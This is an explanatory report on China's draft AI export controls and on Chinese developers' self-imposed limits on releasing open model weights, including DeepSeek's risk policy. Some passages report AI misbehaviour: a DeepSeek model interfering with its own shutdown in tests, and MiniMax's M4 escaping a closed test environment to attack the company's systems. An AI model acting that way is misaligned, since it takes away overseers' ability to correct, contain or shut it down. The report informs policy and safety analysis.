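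Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token, and suppose that its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing needed is six operations for every parameter in use and every token. About two of the six go into running the token through the model, and the other four into working out how to correct the parameters. The total is

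6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is about an eighth of the first threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on roughly 330 trillion tokens, or use more than seven times as much computing in later stages of training as it has used so far. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which easily meets the second test, so it is restricted anyway.

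Most of the largest Chinese models have this design, so the parameter test covers models that a test of training compute alone would miss. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. If Moonshot had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, that would have taken only a quarter of 10^26 operations. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on closed American models also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, but Chinese companies have less computing power, and many of their best models may fall below it.

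A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but it would be harder to avoid the ranking test without building a worse model. Rankings also change. A model that is eighth in the world in March may be fifteenth by June, and could then leave China without a licence if it met neither of the other tests. The annex defines the standard by "mainstream" evaluations, which could produce different rankings, since a model can be in the top ten for programming and well outside it for science. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have met the ranking test on any reasonable reading, because only one closed model was ahead of it on a leading index when it came out.

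Rong names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong puts it in the global top ten. This is Rong's own classification. Token Runner points out that the ministry names no models, and declines to guess which ones it means.

### What could the company still do?

The consequences for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model depend on how its developer takes it abroad. The ministry looks at whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The table covers the case where the developer has not published the model before and the final catalogue keeps the October terms. The last column shows the temporary duty to register, which applies until the final catalogue takes effect.

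| What the developer does | Under the proposed catalogue | Temporary registration |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Needs a licence, which is meant to be automatic | Yes, if open release counts as licensing technology abroad |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Free of the controls on large models | Not among the listed cases |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence, normally after review | Yes, as a licence to use the technology abroad |
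| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic | Depends on whether the developer licenses it to a foreign subsidiary |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or other devices | Free of the controls on large models | Not among the listed cases |
| Sells the model and its patents to a foreign company | Needs a licence, normally after review | Yes |

The first and third rows show that the proposed controls are stricter on an installation for one customer than on open release. If the developer installs the model for one bank in Brazil, officials can examine the deal and refuse it. If the developer releases the model to everyone in the world, including the bank, it gets a licence on application. This is strange, because the developer knows who the bank is and can write conditions into the contract, which makes the installation easier to control than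 open release. A rule meant mainly to keep dangerous models away from criminals would be stricter on open release.

The ministry says the concession is meant to support an open-source ecosystem. Its spokesperson grouped open-sourcing AI technology with other favoured exports: building company-owned data centres abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Companies should be able to make any of these exports more or less as soon as they declare them.

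This is much faster than the ordinary procedure. China's regulations on technology trade give officials 30 working days to decide whether to allow the export of a restricted technology, and the exporter must then negotiate a contract and apply again for the licence itself. That process would be hard to apply to open release, because developers don't sign contracts with the thousands of people who download their models. It would also have delayed recent releases such as Kimi K3, whose weights came out eleven days after the hosted version.

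Even an automatic licence would be a real change, because a developer would have to tell the government before releasing a model. The government could also later stop granting automatic licences for the most capable models without a new law. The commerce ministry plans to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. It can tighten the terms, although the spokesperson mentioned only removing outdated technologies.

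### Do the controls apply to models that are already public?

The draft excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain "through open source, published academic papers, or other means", in Global Times' translation. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro would face no real restriction, whatever their size or rank. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use the exclusion if a foreign customer wanted to run the model on its own servers.

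The exclusion does not extend to new open models, as Token Runner explains. A new release is one of the cases for automatic licensing, which would be unnecessary if new releases were exempt. If they were exempt, a company could also escape the controls on any technology by publishing it.

Updates are a harder case. Kimi K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as K3, and Moonshot presumably kept much of the earlier model's design. A company could argue that the technology in such an update is already public and that only the parameter values have changed. But those values make the new model more capable, so a regulator who cared about capability should treat them as a new technology. Neither the announcement nor the official answers settle this. The question is mostly about paperwork while licences for open release are automatic, but it would become important if officials began to refuse them.

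The Chinese draft covers both open and closed models, although it makes the licence for open ones easy to get. The Biden administration's rule restricted open release less, since it exempted published weights altogether.

### What do companies have to do already?

The duty to register began on the day of the announcement. It applies to exports of every technology in the annex, including exports that companies had started but not finished. It covers four situations: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing a technology in China for use abroad, a foreign party becoming its owner or controller, and any other case that the ministry specifies. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is in the annex.

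Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, stressed that the duty took effect quickly, but also that export control usually does not mean an export ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW, noted that the duty covers cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as traditional technology transfers. Both comments appear in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), a summary of an article in the Emirati newspaper The National.

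The announcement does not list open release among the four situations. The closest is licensing technology for use abroad, since a developer that publishes weights normally attaches a licence that foreigners can accept. At least one company has taken this to cover open release. Yicai's news brief *MINIMAX* (2026) reports that on 23 October MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models, including some unreleased ones. MiniMax needed only a week to register them, so the procedure was evidently not much of an obstacle.

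Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the duty to register took effect. The model was well over the limit of 2 trillion parameters, so on MiniMax's reading Moonshot had to register it before releasing it. If it did, K3.1 Pro was one of the first open models near the frontier that the Chinese government knew about through a formal export procedure before release.

The government learns little about safety from a registration. A company reports who it is, who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much the export is worth. For an open release, the recipient could be anyone, the destination anywhere and the use anything. The main items listed in the announcement do not include test results on hacking, biology or loss of control. Officials could request those results separately, but they would not have learned from a registration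 alone that K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.

A company that registers has only informed the ministry. Registration does not mean that the ministry has permitted the export or judged it to be safe, so MiniMax's announcement is not evidence that officials had examined and approved its models.

### Could a company publish a model that writes malicious code?

It is unclear from the official answers on AI whether the concession for open source extends to prohibited technologies. The spokesperson referred to open-sourcing "AI technologies" in general and did not limit the promise to restricted ones. In the answer on biomedicine, by contrast, a similar list of favoured exports applies explicitly to restricted technologies. Someone who wanted to publish a prohibited AI technology could cite this difference to argue that the concession covers it.

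That reading is probably wrong, because an automatic licence is still a licence, and Chinese law provides licences only for restricted technologies and forbids the export of prohibited ones. The reading also fits poorly with the purpose of the ban, because publishing the technology would make it available to the groups the spokesperson warned about. The spokesperson said that AI which generates malicious code could help attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger China and the rest of the world if "non-state actors" or malicious organizations got hold of it.

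The exclusion for already public technology is less clearly limited, because the announcement applies it to all the AI entries. If a Chinese group had published a tool for generating malicious code in 2025, it would apparently remain outside the controls, even though the ministry considers the technology dangerous enough to prohibit. This makes some practical sense, since an export ban cannot recall copies already in circulation.

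The more important uncertainty is what counts as malicious-code technology. A specialized program that writes computer viruses and keeps altering them to avoid detection clearly counts. British tests have shown that a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write attack code when asked. If the prohibition covers every model with that ability, it would forbid the open release of China's best models, and the promise of automatic licences would have almost no practical effect.

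The structure of the list suggests a narrower meaning. General models have their own entry, with criteria for size and rank, and the ministry put the largest of them in the restricted category. It would make little sense to restrict those models and then prohibit them for being good at programming. In one answer, the spokesperson also described the prohibited technology as AI that drives the process autonomously, which fits a dedicated attack system better than a chatbot that answers requests.

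The draft only restricts AI that helps find security flaws, which raises a similar question. Defenders need such tools as much as attackers do, so a ban would be hard to justify. But if the concession applies, a developer could publish even a very powerful flaw-finding system with an automatic licence. This is the draft's biggest difference from Huang Li's proposal, which would treat the ability to find system vulnerabilities as a reason to forbid publication. The draft is also milder than the proposal by Chen Bing, who wanted a security assessment before anyone opened frontier technology.

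### Is the aim to prevent misuse or to keep technology at home?

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson wanted to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", wording close to that of Xi's Shanghai speech in July. The spokesperson also spoke of guarding against technology going out of control (*shikong*) and spreading improperly. This explanation links loss of control to technology crossing borders more directly than Xi did. It does not show that officials fear rogue AI, since an export regulator would worry about technology spreading beyond the state's reach anyway.

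Chinese commentators have emphasized a different aim. Global Times reported that analysts saw the update as necessary for national security and for "preventing the outflow of core technologies". Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told the paper that the catalogue would keep other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology while restricting China's access to theirs. Rong says China's approach to AI has entered a stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first. In Global Times, Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, praised the catalogue as a way both to stop dangerous technology from spreading and to protect national security.

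Rong's main evidence is the Manus affair. Manus, an AI agent that drew wide attention in the spring of 2025, originated in China, but the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal. Manus said in August that it would remain independent. Rong says the affair pushed the government towards firmer export rules.

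The registration duty fits this account closely. It applies in four situations, none of which concerns a dangerous capability. One is a foreign party taking control of technology in China, which is what officials feared Meta would do.

Much of the rest of the list also has little to do with AI misuse. Twelve entries concern solar power, where Chinese companies lead the world. The ministry justifies them by citing uses in space and defence, but solar panels pose no loss-of-control risk. Rong notes that the chip thresholds in the AI entries are low enough to cover designs from most of China's leading chip companies, and that those companies can still sell finished chips abroad. This protects knowledge that competitors could copy while still allowing companies to export their products, as a country would do to defend an industry.

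The bans on malicious-code technology and on certain work with disease-causing microbes support the official account, as does the restriction on flaw-finding AI, because all three deal with serious misuse. For large models, the evidence is more mixed. Size, computing and rank are rough signs of how dangerous a model might be, and regulators elsewhere have used computing thresholds for the same reason. But the entry contains no test of how much a model could help an attacker or poisoner. A small model with specialist knowledge of pathogens might therefore not need a licence, even though a larger one in the top ten for writing and arithmetic would.

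The draft's concession to open release is difficult to explain if the aim is safety. The spokesperson worried about non-state actors, who gain more from published weights than from a licensing deal between two companies. The draft fits fairly well with the aim of keeping technology in China. Foreign competitors can download published weights, but the weights do not include the company's training data, methods or engineers, and publishing them does not transfer ownership of the company. Beijing can therefore let Moonshot give away a finished model while preventing an American company from acquiring the means to make the next one.

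The list may also be useful as a bargaining chip in talks on international AI governance, as Rong describes it. The ministry published it three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to discuss AI and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might respond with its own restrictions, according to China Money Network's summary. The ministry says the revision is routine and is not aimed at any country. The first claim is partly true, because the ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but adding 23 AI technologies at once is hardly routine.

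Diplomacy might also explain one of the concessions. The spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports between members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization if members need the technology for training, sharing or joint rules. Members could therefore receive some restricted technology more easily than other countries.

### What happened after the comment period?

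The ministry invited public comments until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the thresholds and the control policies, and specifically on the concessions. Automatic licensing for open release could therefore still be tightened or loosened. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October, before the comment period closed.

Six days after the deadline, official media were still praising open weights. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), which Xinhua republished, opened with Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro and called it the largest open model in the world. The article cited industry ministry figures of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models, and reported that Chinese models had led OpenRouter's weekly usage for 29 consecutive weeks. The reporter described the benefits of open weights at length but mentioned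 neither the export draft nor any danger from publishing open-weight models.

The Party's main newspaper would be unlikely to praise K3.1 Pro so warmly if the leadership thought releasing it was a mistake. The article is weaker evidence about the final catalogue, because the commerce ministry could keep automatic licences for models like K3.1 Pro and still require a proper review of stronger ones. Companies must keep registering until the revised catalogue takes effect.

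## Why are Chinese companies setting their own limits on open release?

The October export draft would let developers decide in nearly every case whether to publish weights. Some had already begun to limit what they release. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and MiniMax kept some abilities of its new M4 model out of the public version. DeepSeek made the strongest written commitment, a policy on when it will not publish a model. There is no public evidence that the government ordered any of these steps, although the companies had good reason to think it might soon ask for similar limits.

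### What does DeepSeek's policy require?

DeepSeek used to treat open release as automatic. In an undated explanation of how its models work, it wrote that "we publicly release all model weights" under the permissive MIT licence. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its Systemic Risk Management Policy on its website. The file was gone by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网. The report relied on copies saved by social media users and gives no reason for the removal. Ma still described the policy as DeepSeek's own in Global Times on 8 December. The company may therefore have removed the file only to correct it, but outsiders cannot be sure that every detail still holds.

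The policy covers four dangers: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Official Chinese texts use "loss of control" in several senses, but 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that DeepSeek uses it to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek's examples include a model that copies itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals.

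For each danger, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model can have a dangerous ability without tending to use it. The policy's example, reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), is a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to.

DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. Before publishing weights, it tests the model in all four areas without the hosted service's guardrails. However, the published accounts of the policy do not mention tests of versions fine-tuned to remove refusals.

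DeepSeek uses the results to place the model at one of three levels in each area, comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a controlled service. Overall rankings do not count. The table combines 赵's account with the fullest one, by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Level | The model's ability in one area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
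|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the best closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee's approval |

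The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts as needed. Some of the people who decide whether a model is safe to publish therefore also work on the product. DeepSeek partly addresses this by keeping the teams that test models independent of those that release them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

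### How would the policy apply to one model?

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that is worse than the best open model at biology and chemistry but as good as the best closed model at hacking. It is slightly better than the best open model at manipulation, though still behind the closed ones, and weak in the abilities that matter for loss of control.

| Area | Level | What DeepSeek must show |
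|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | L1 | That the model passes the ordinary assessment |
| Cyberattack | L3 | That the remaining risk is below the red line by a sufficient margin |
| Manipulation | L2 | That the model has been through a red-line analysis and meets the extra conditions |
| Loss of control | L1 | That the model passes the ordinary assessment |

DeepSeek cannot release a model's biology abilities while withholding its hacking abilities, because the same weights produce both. Whether it can release the model therefore depends on the cyberattack result. A developer that looked only at average scores might miss this, since the model could be quite ordinary overall.

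A model's level depends on how it compares with other models, while a red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable whatever other models can do. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, there are five kinds of red line across the four areas, and DeepSeek judges them by where people will use the model, who might use it to do harm and which of its abilities would help them.

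For this model, the evaluators would have to consider a criminal group that rents enough computing power and runs the weights without filters. They would estimate how likely a large attack was and how much damage it could do. 程 reports that they must also record how uncertain the estimate is and how much risk this release adds, both by itself and to the total from all releases. The committee could approve publication only if the result was still well below the red line. That would be hard to show for a model as good at hacking as the ones American companies keep on their own servers.

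If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek can also offer the model only through its website and API, where guardrails would work, if the model passes the separate assessment for hosting.

How strict these assessments are depends heavily on the people doing them. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each release. The card will confirm that the assessment took place, summarize the test results and give the reasons for publishing the model.

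### Can a model become safer on paper without changing?

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model can drop from L3 to L1 without any change to its weights. If the model in the example scores 70 on a hacking test in January, when the best open model scores 50 and the best closed one 70, it is at L3. If by July another company has published an open model that scores 75, and the best closed model has reached 90, DeepSeek's model is at L1 for cyberattack and needs only the ordinary assessment.

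There is a good argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. A criminal who can already download a model that scores 75 gains little from one that scores 70, and keeping the weaker model private would deprive defenders and researchers of it for almost no benefit. But the least careful developer in the world can then lower the standard for everyone who uses the same kind of scale. Two cautious companies could also lower it by taking turns, if each company's release made the other's next one look routine.

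This has already begun to matter for hacking, because the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November raised the level of the best open model. A DeepSeek model slightly weaker than K3.1 Pro would now be at L1 for cyberattack, but could well have been at L2 in October.

The red-line analysis only partly offsets the problem. The red lines do not move when a competitor releases a model, and DeepSeek has to measure any model at L2 or L3 against them. However, 程 reports that DeepSeek does a red-line analysis only at those two levels. A model that falls to L1 does not get one, even if an identical model would have failed it six months earlier. DeepSeek can still stop any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and the cumulative estimate could reveal a series of small increases. But it would be simpler to do a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed level of ability.

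The policy would not have restricted the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though the model interfered with its own shutdown in Concordia's tests. It trailed the best open models in every area tested, so it would have been at L1 in all of them. DeepSeek may not reach L3 for a long time if its models stay several months behind the best closed ones, because the L3 threshold moves with those models.

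### What have other companies held back?

Moonshot's step was more concrete than DeepSeek's because it changed a model that people can now download. The company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the model scored 81 percent on one hacking test and would have scored 90.5 percent without the filtering. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

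Casper and colleagues had left open whether data filtering can reduce a model's hacking ability, and in this case it did so slightly. K3.1 Pro probably kept most of that ability because it is very good at programming in general. Moonshot could have filtered more aggressively, but the model might then have become worse at the programming that customers pay for.

MiniMax described more alarming abilities in its M4 model, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. Ma reports that in MiniMax's own tests and training, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known weaknesses and found many serious flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined flaws to escape from a closed test environment and attack the company's own systems, which led MiniMax to strengthen those systems. The company restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would give them only to a small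 number of "compliant domestic research institutions".

Ma does not explain how MiniMax restricted them. If MiniMax trained the model to refuse, users could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The restriction should last longer if MiniMax instead published a separate model that never learned the skills.

MiniMax's choice of recipients suggests that it had concerns beyond misuse. Some of the software that M4 can attack is used all over the world, so a company worried only about misuse could have included trustworthy foreign laboratories. Keeping the full version in China also avoids any trouble with the proposed export controls. Washington made a similar choice when it limited Mythos to selected American organizations.

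观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, to make publishing the weights less risky. It does not say which models they changed or by how much, so the measures cannot be compared with Moonshot's. Z.ai has done more in public, including work on Concordia's guide for open models.

Apart from DeepSeek's policy and the guide, all of these measures mainly address hacking. None of the companies is reported to have delayed a model or removed an ability because of biological risks or loss of control. Their models may not yet be dangerous in those ways, or the companies may be acting first on the danger that is easiest to measure and that could harm their own computers.

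### Are the companies really worried?

The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of worry than their written statements. Moonshot accepted a lower score although developers advertise their scores, and Z.ai let competitors get ahead while it held back its weights. MiniMax's own model had attacked the company's infrastructure, which would worry most engineers regardless of the government's views. DeepSeek has not yet visibly given up anything because of its policy, but it commissioned Concordia's critical study, which came out on 25 November, about a week before the policy.

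Commercial motives can produce the same behaviour. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release in full is also advertising the model. A safety rule that keeps the best version on the company's own servers protects revenue as well as the public, and Alibaba has already closed several models for business reasons. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety and profit conflict. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not set out how the committee should weigh the two.

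American companies had also made restraint more normal. On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to release, and said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Twelve days later Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. 刘 and 观察者网 both present DeepSeek's policy as part of this trend. A company gives up less by holding back when its leading competitors are slowing down too, and a Chinese company without a safety policy would increasingly have looked careless.

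### Does European law explain DeepSeek's policy?

European influence is easy to see in the wording of DeepSeek's policy. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act, singles out the same four dangers as DeepSeek, except that it also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. The code's definition of loss of control is nearly identical to the one that 赵 reports, including the examples of self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) shows that the policy also deals with "systemic risk" from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", and the Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities".

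DeepSeek has a practical reason to use this language. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A written policy would help DeepSeek answer the Commission's questions and would reassure customers elsewhere who are unsure whether to trust a Chinese model.

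But similar wording does not prove that Europe was the reason. The code is one of the most detailed documents of its kind, so a company writing a policy for other reasons might well have copied from it. No account of the policy says that DeepSeek has signed the code. The three levels are DeepSeek's own, and the red lines come from a Chinese framework. ChinaTechNews says that organizations under the AI Act may still need to test the downloaded weights themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

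The case that companies are setting limits to avoid liability is weaker. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and terms of use are meant to cover the harms in the policy. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTechNews' report that DeepSeek will keep the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek would need to add separate terms, which a criminal would ignore. A careful risk assessment could help the company show in court that it had acted responsibly, but could also be evidence that it knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

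### What links the state to these steps?

The most specific link to government rules is DeepSeek's ethics committee. China's 2023 research ethics rules require organizations that do sensitive AI work to set up such a committee with at least seven members, the same minimum that DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek therefore probably needed a committee anyway, but the rules did not require the company to use it to decide which weights to publish, or to create levels based on rival models.

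In July, Reuters reported on talks between the commerce ministry and three Chinese companies. Two of the three later took steps of their own: Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Alibaba promised to reduce its models' hacking ability. The timing is consistent with official pressure, but the report did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

The October export draft probably doesn't explain Moonshot's decision to remove the material from its training data. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministry published the draft, so it must have removed the material before the draft came out. The ministry says it consulted the main companies, so Moonshot might have known about the plans in advance, but it has not been named as one of those consulted. The draft more plausibly influenced the later steps by MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent, because its entries on malicious code and security flaws are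 close to the abilities these companies have chosen to limit.

Expected regulation is therefore a better explanation than a direct order. Developers know that a general AI law is in preparation and that the ministry could still tighten the automatic licences for open release. A company that can show it already screens its models has a stronger case for keeping those licences. It may also hope officials will copy its screening method. DeepSeek would presumably prefer that to a fixed limit on model size.

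State media have welcomed the companies' restraint without crediting the government for it. In Ma's article, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications calls the new rules "self-initiated" and says they mean stricter thresholds for the most advanced models, "not an abandonment of open sourcing". Global Times would have little reason to mention a private instruction, so its silence is weak evidence that there was none. No known order, official request or insider account links the authorities to a particular restriction. No one has publicly explained why DeepSeek's policy disappeared from its website after a day. Officials may have objected, but the company may equally have found a mistake or decided it didn't want the attention.

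## Does Beijing's view of the risks explain its tolerance?

Some Chinese companies now limit their own releases, but the government has not publicly required this. Its view of the risks probably explains part of its tolerance of open releases, because several of the gravest dangers seem smaller to Beijing than to a foreign safety institute. However, there is no public evidence that officials examined a particular model and found its dangers acceptable. One of the more reassuring arguments, that American companies will encounter new dangers first, weakened during 2026.

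Four explanations fit the continued releases, and until early 2026 they all predicted the same thing. The table shows what each one predicts will happen as models become more capable.

| Explanation | What should happen as models improve | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Officials think the gravest dangers are remote | They rarely discuss them, and policy stays the same | Xi warned of loss of control in 2026, and ministries discussed limits |
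| Officials take the dangers seriously but think current models fall short of them | They test models against a known limit and tighten the rules as models approach it | Researchers have set red lines, but no state body is known to enforce one |
| Officials accept real danger for strategic gain | They restrict releases when the gains shrink, or when China might lose control of its technology | The October export draft is lenient on open release and stricter on sales of technology |
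| Officials have not decided, and agencies disagree | They consult, use vague wording and write rules that are easy to change | The draft promises automatic licences that the commerce ministry could later withdraw |

The idea that officials think the dangers are remote fits 2026 less well than it fits the years when Chinese models were far behind. It could still be true of some dangers, since an official may expect AI-assisted hacking next month and rogue AI in thirty years. But Sheehan and Singer already saw signs in the second AI Safety Governance Framework that the Party feared AI might escape human control, and therefore the Party's control.

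The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro counts against the idea that Beijing has set a limit on how dangerous a released model can be. British testers found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, and People's Daily praised its release. If officials do have a limit for hacking ability, either K3.1 Pro falls below it or nobody checked the model against it.

The last two explanations can both be true. In July, Gradient Flow found that officials had made no decision and were considering options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Webster likewise thinks the government has embraced open models without settling how to balance them against security. Companies keep releasing models while officials debate, and the strategic gains make it easier to put off a decision.

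### Does surveillance make political misuse unlikely?

Webster doubts that dissidents' use of open models would cause a clampdown. People outside China often suppose that these models will eventually threaten the Party because censors cannot control them, but anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. A dissident could privately run a model that writes what public chatbots refuse to write, but the authorities could probably trace the text once it spread. Webster adds that if discontent were wide enough to overwhelm the state's targeted repression, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

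Webster also mentions the cost of running the most capable models, but this does little to prevent political misuse, because a much smaller model can write a leaflet. The Party protects itself mainly by controlling distribution, which works against AI-written text much as it does against text written by people. It works less well against people who write for Chinese readers abroad, but they can use foreign models anyway.

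This may help explain how agencies in Beijing divide the work. If published weights do little political harm, the internet regulator, the CAC, has little reason of its own to object to them. Instead, the commerce ministry, which deals with technology leaving the country, raised the idea of limits with companies. But confidence about political control is no reason for confidence about cyberattacks or disease, since the police's ability to trace a forbidden essay does not protect a power station from a foreign hacker.

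### How many people can run the largest models?

A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models posed little danger, because few people can run them at scale and the United States already has better ones.

The hardware is a real obstacle. At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, such as Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes. Holding it would require 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, and answering questions would require more memory. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce this to ten chips, though it usually reduces quality somewhat. Few individuals have such equipment, but many companies could afford it.

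Users can also rent access. An analyst in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once its weights were public, and several companies offered it on the first day. Hosts can ban users who abuse the model, but attackers will look for a host with lax controls.

The engineer's point holds for the United States, since publishing K3.1 Pro probably gave American intelligence agencies nothing they lacked. But other governments and criminal groups are in a different position, because in June Washington stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought this could greatly increase the use of open models, including Chinese ones. Attackers can switch to them too. As the United States restricts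 its best models more tightly, a comparable Chinese release adds more to what everyone else can do.

Webster asks whether anyone has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only a good enough open model. He answers, "Maybe and maybe not." When Anthropic used Mythos to find old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, it also had a team of security experts and vast computing power. China was also already very vulnerable to US sabotage and spying, so a better model changes the form of that threat more than it creates a new one.

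This plausibly describes how the risk looks to an official who worries mainly about American spies. An official responsible for hospitals should be more concerned, because extortion gangs are common and can attack a poorly defended network without Anthropic's resources.

### Will a follower see the danger first?

Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces unexpected dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first. By a common estimate, the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind American ones. If an American model helped people make a weapon, Chinese officials would have about six months to block the open release of a comparable model. They could also see which remedies worked in the United States and let releases continue with those in place.

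This works only if the danger is discovered before a comparable Chinese model is released. Suppose people discover it three months after the American model comes out. If the Chinese model is six months behind, Beijing has three months to act. But K3.1 Pro's weights came out only 64 days after a closed model reached the same score on one general index. With that gap, anyone could have downloaded the Chinese model for almost a month before the danger was discovered. The gap in hacking ability is longer, at about five months, but if a danger is discovered later than that, published weights can't be withdrawn as a closed model can.

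Officials may believe they have more time than the tests suggest. Cheung and Wang cite leaked minutes in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of computing power left China two years behind. Tang Jie of Z.ai said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. The gap could also shrink because American companies slow down, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model, and Beijing would then have less warning.

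Mythos tested this argument. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted it because of its hacking ability. Beijing seems to have noticed. A Reuters report on the commerce ministry's meetings with companies, carried by the Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), links China's efforts to safeguard its own AI to concern about models like Mythos. Over about seven months, officials consulted companies, drafted export controls and began requiring registration, but on 4 November Moonshot still published the weights of a model with comparable hacking ability. Moonshot had at least removed some cyberattack material from the training data. The government either accepted the remaining danger or failed to agree on a response in time.

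Anthropic had made that warning public, but a company could instead keep its most dangerous model for its own staff. Chinese officials would then learn only what the company chose to reveal or what their spies found out. They may also learn little from a publicly known model if few people can use it. Anthropic let only selected American organizations use Mythos, and those organizations' behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals would do with the same ability.

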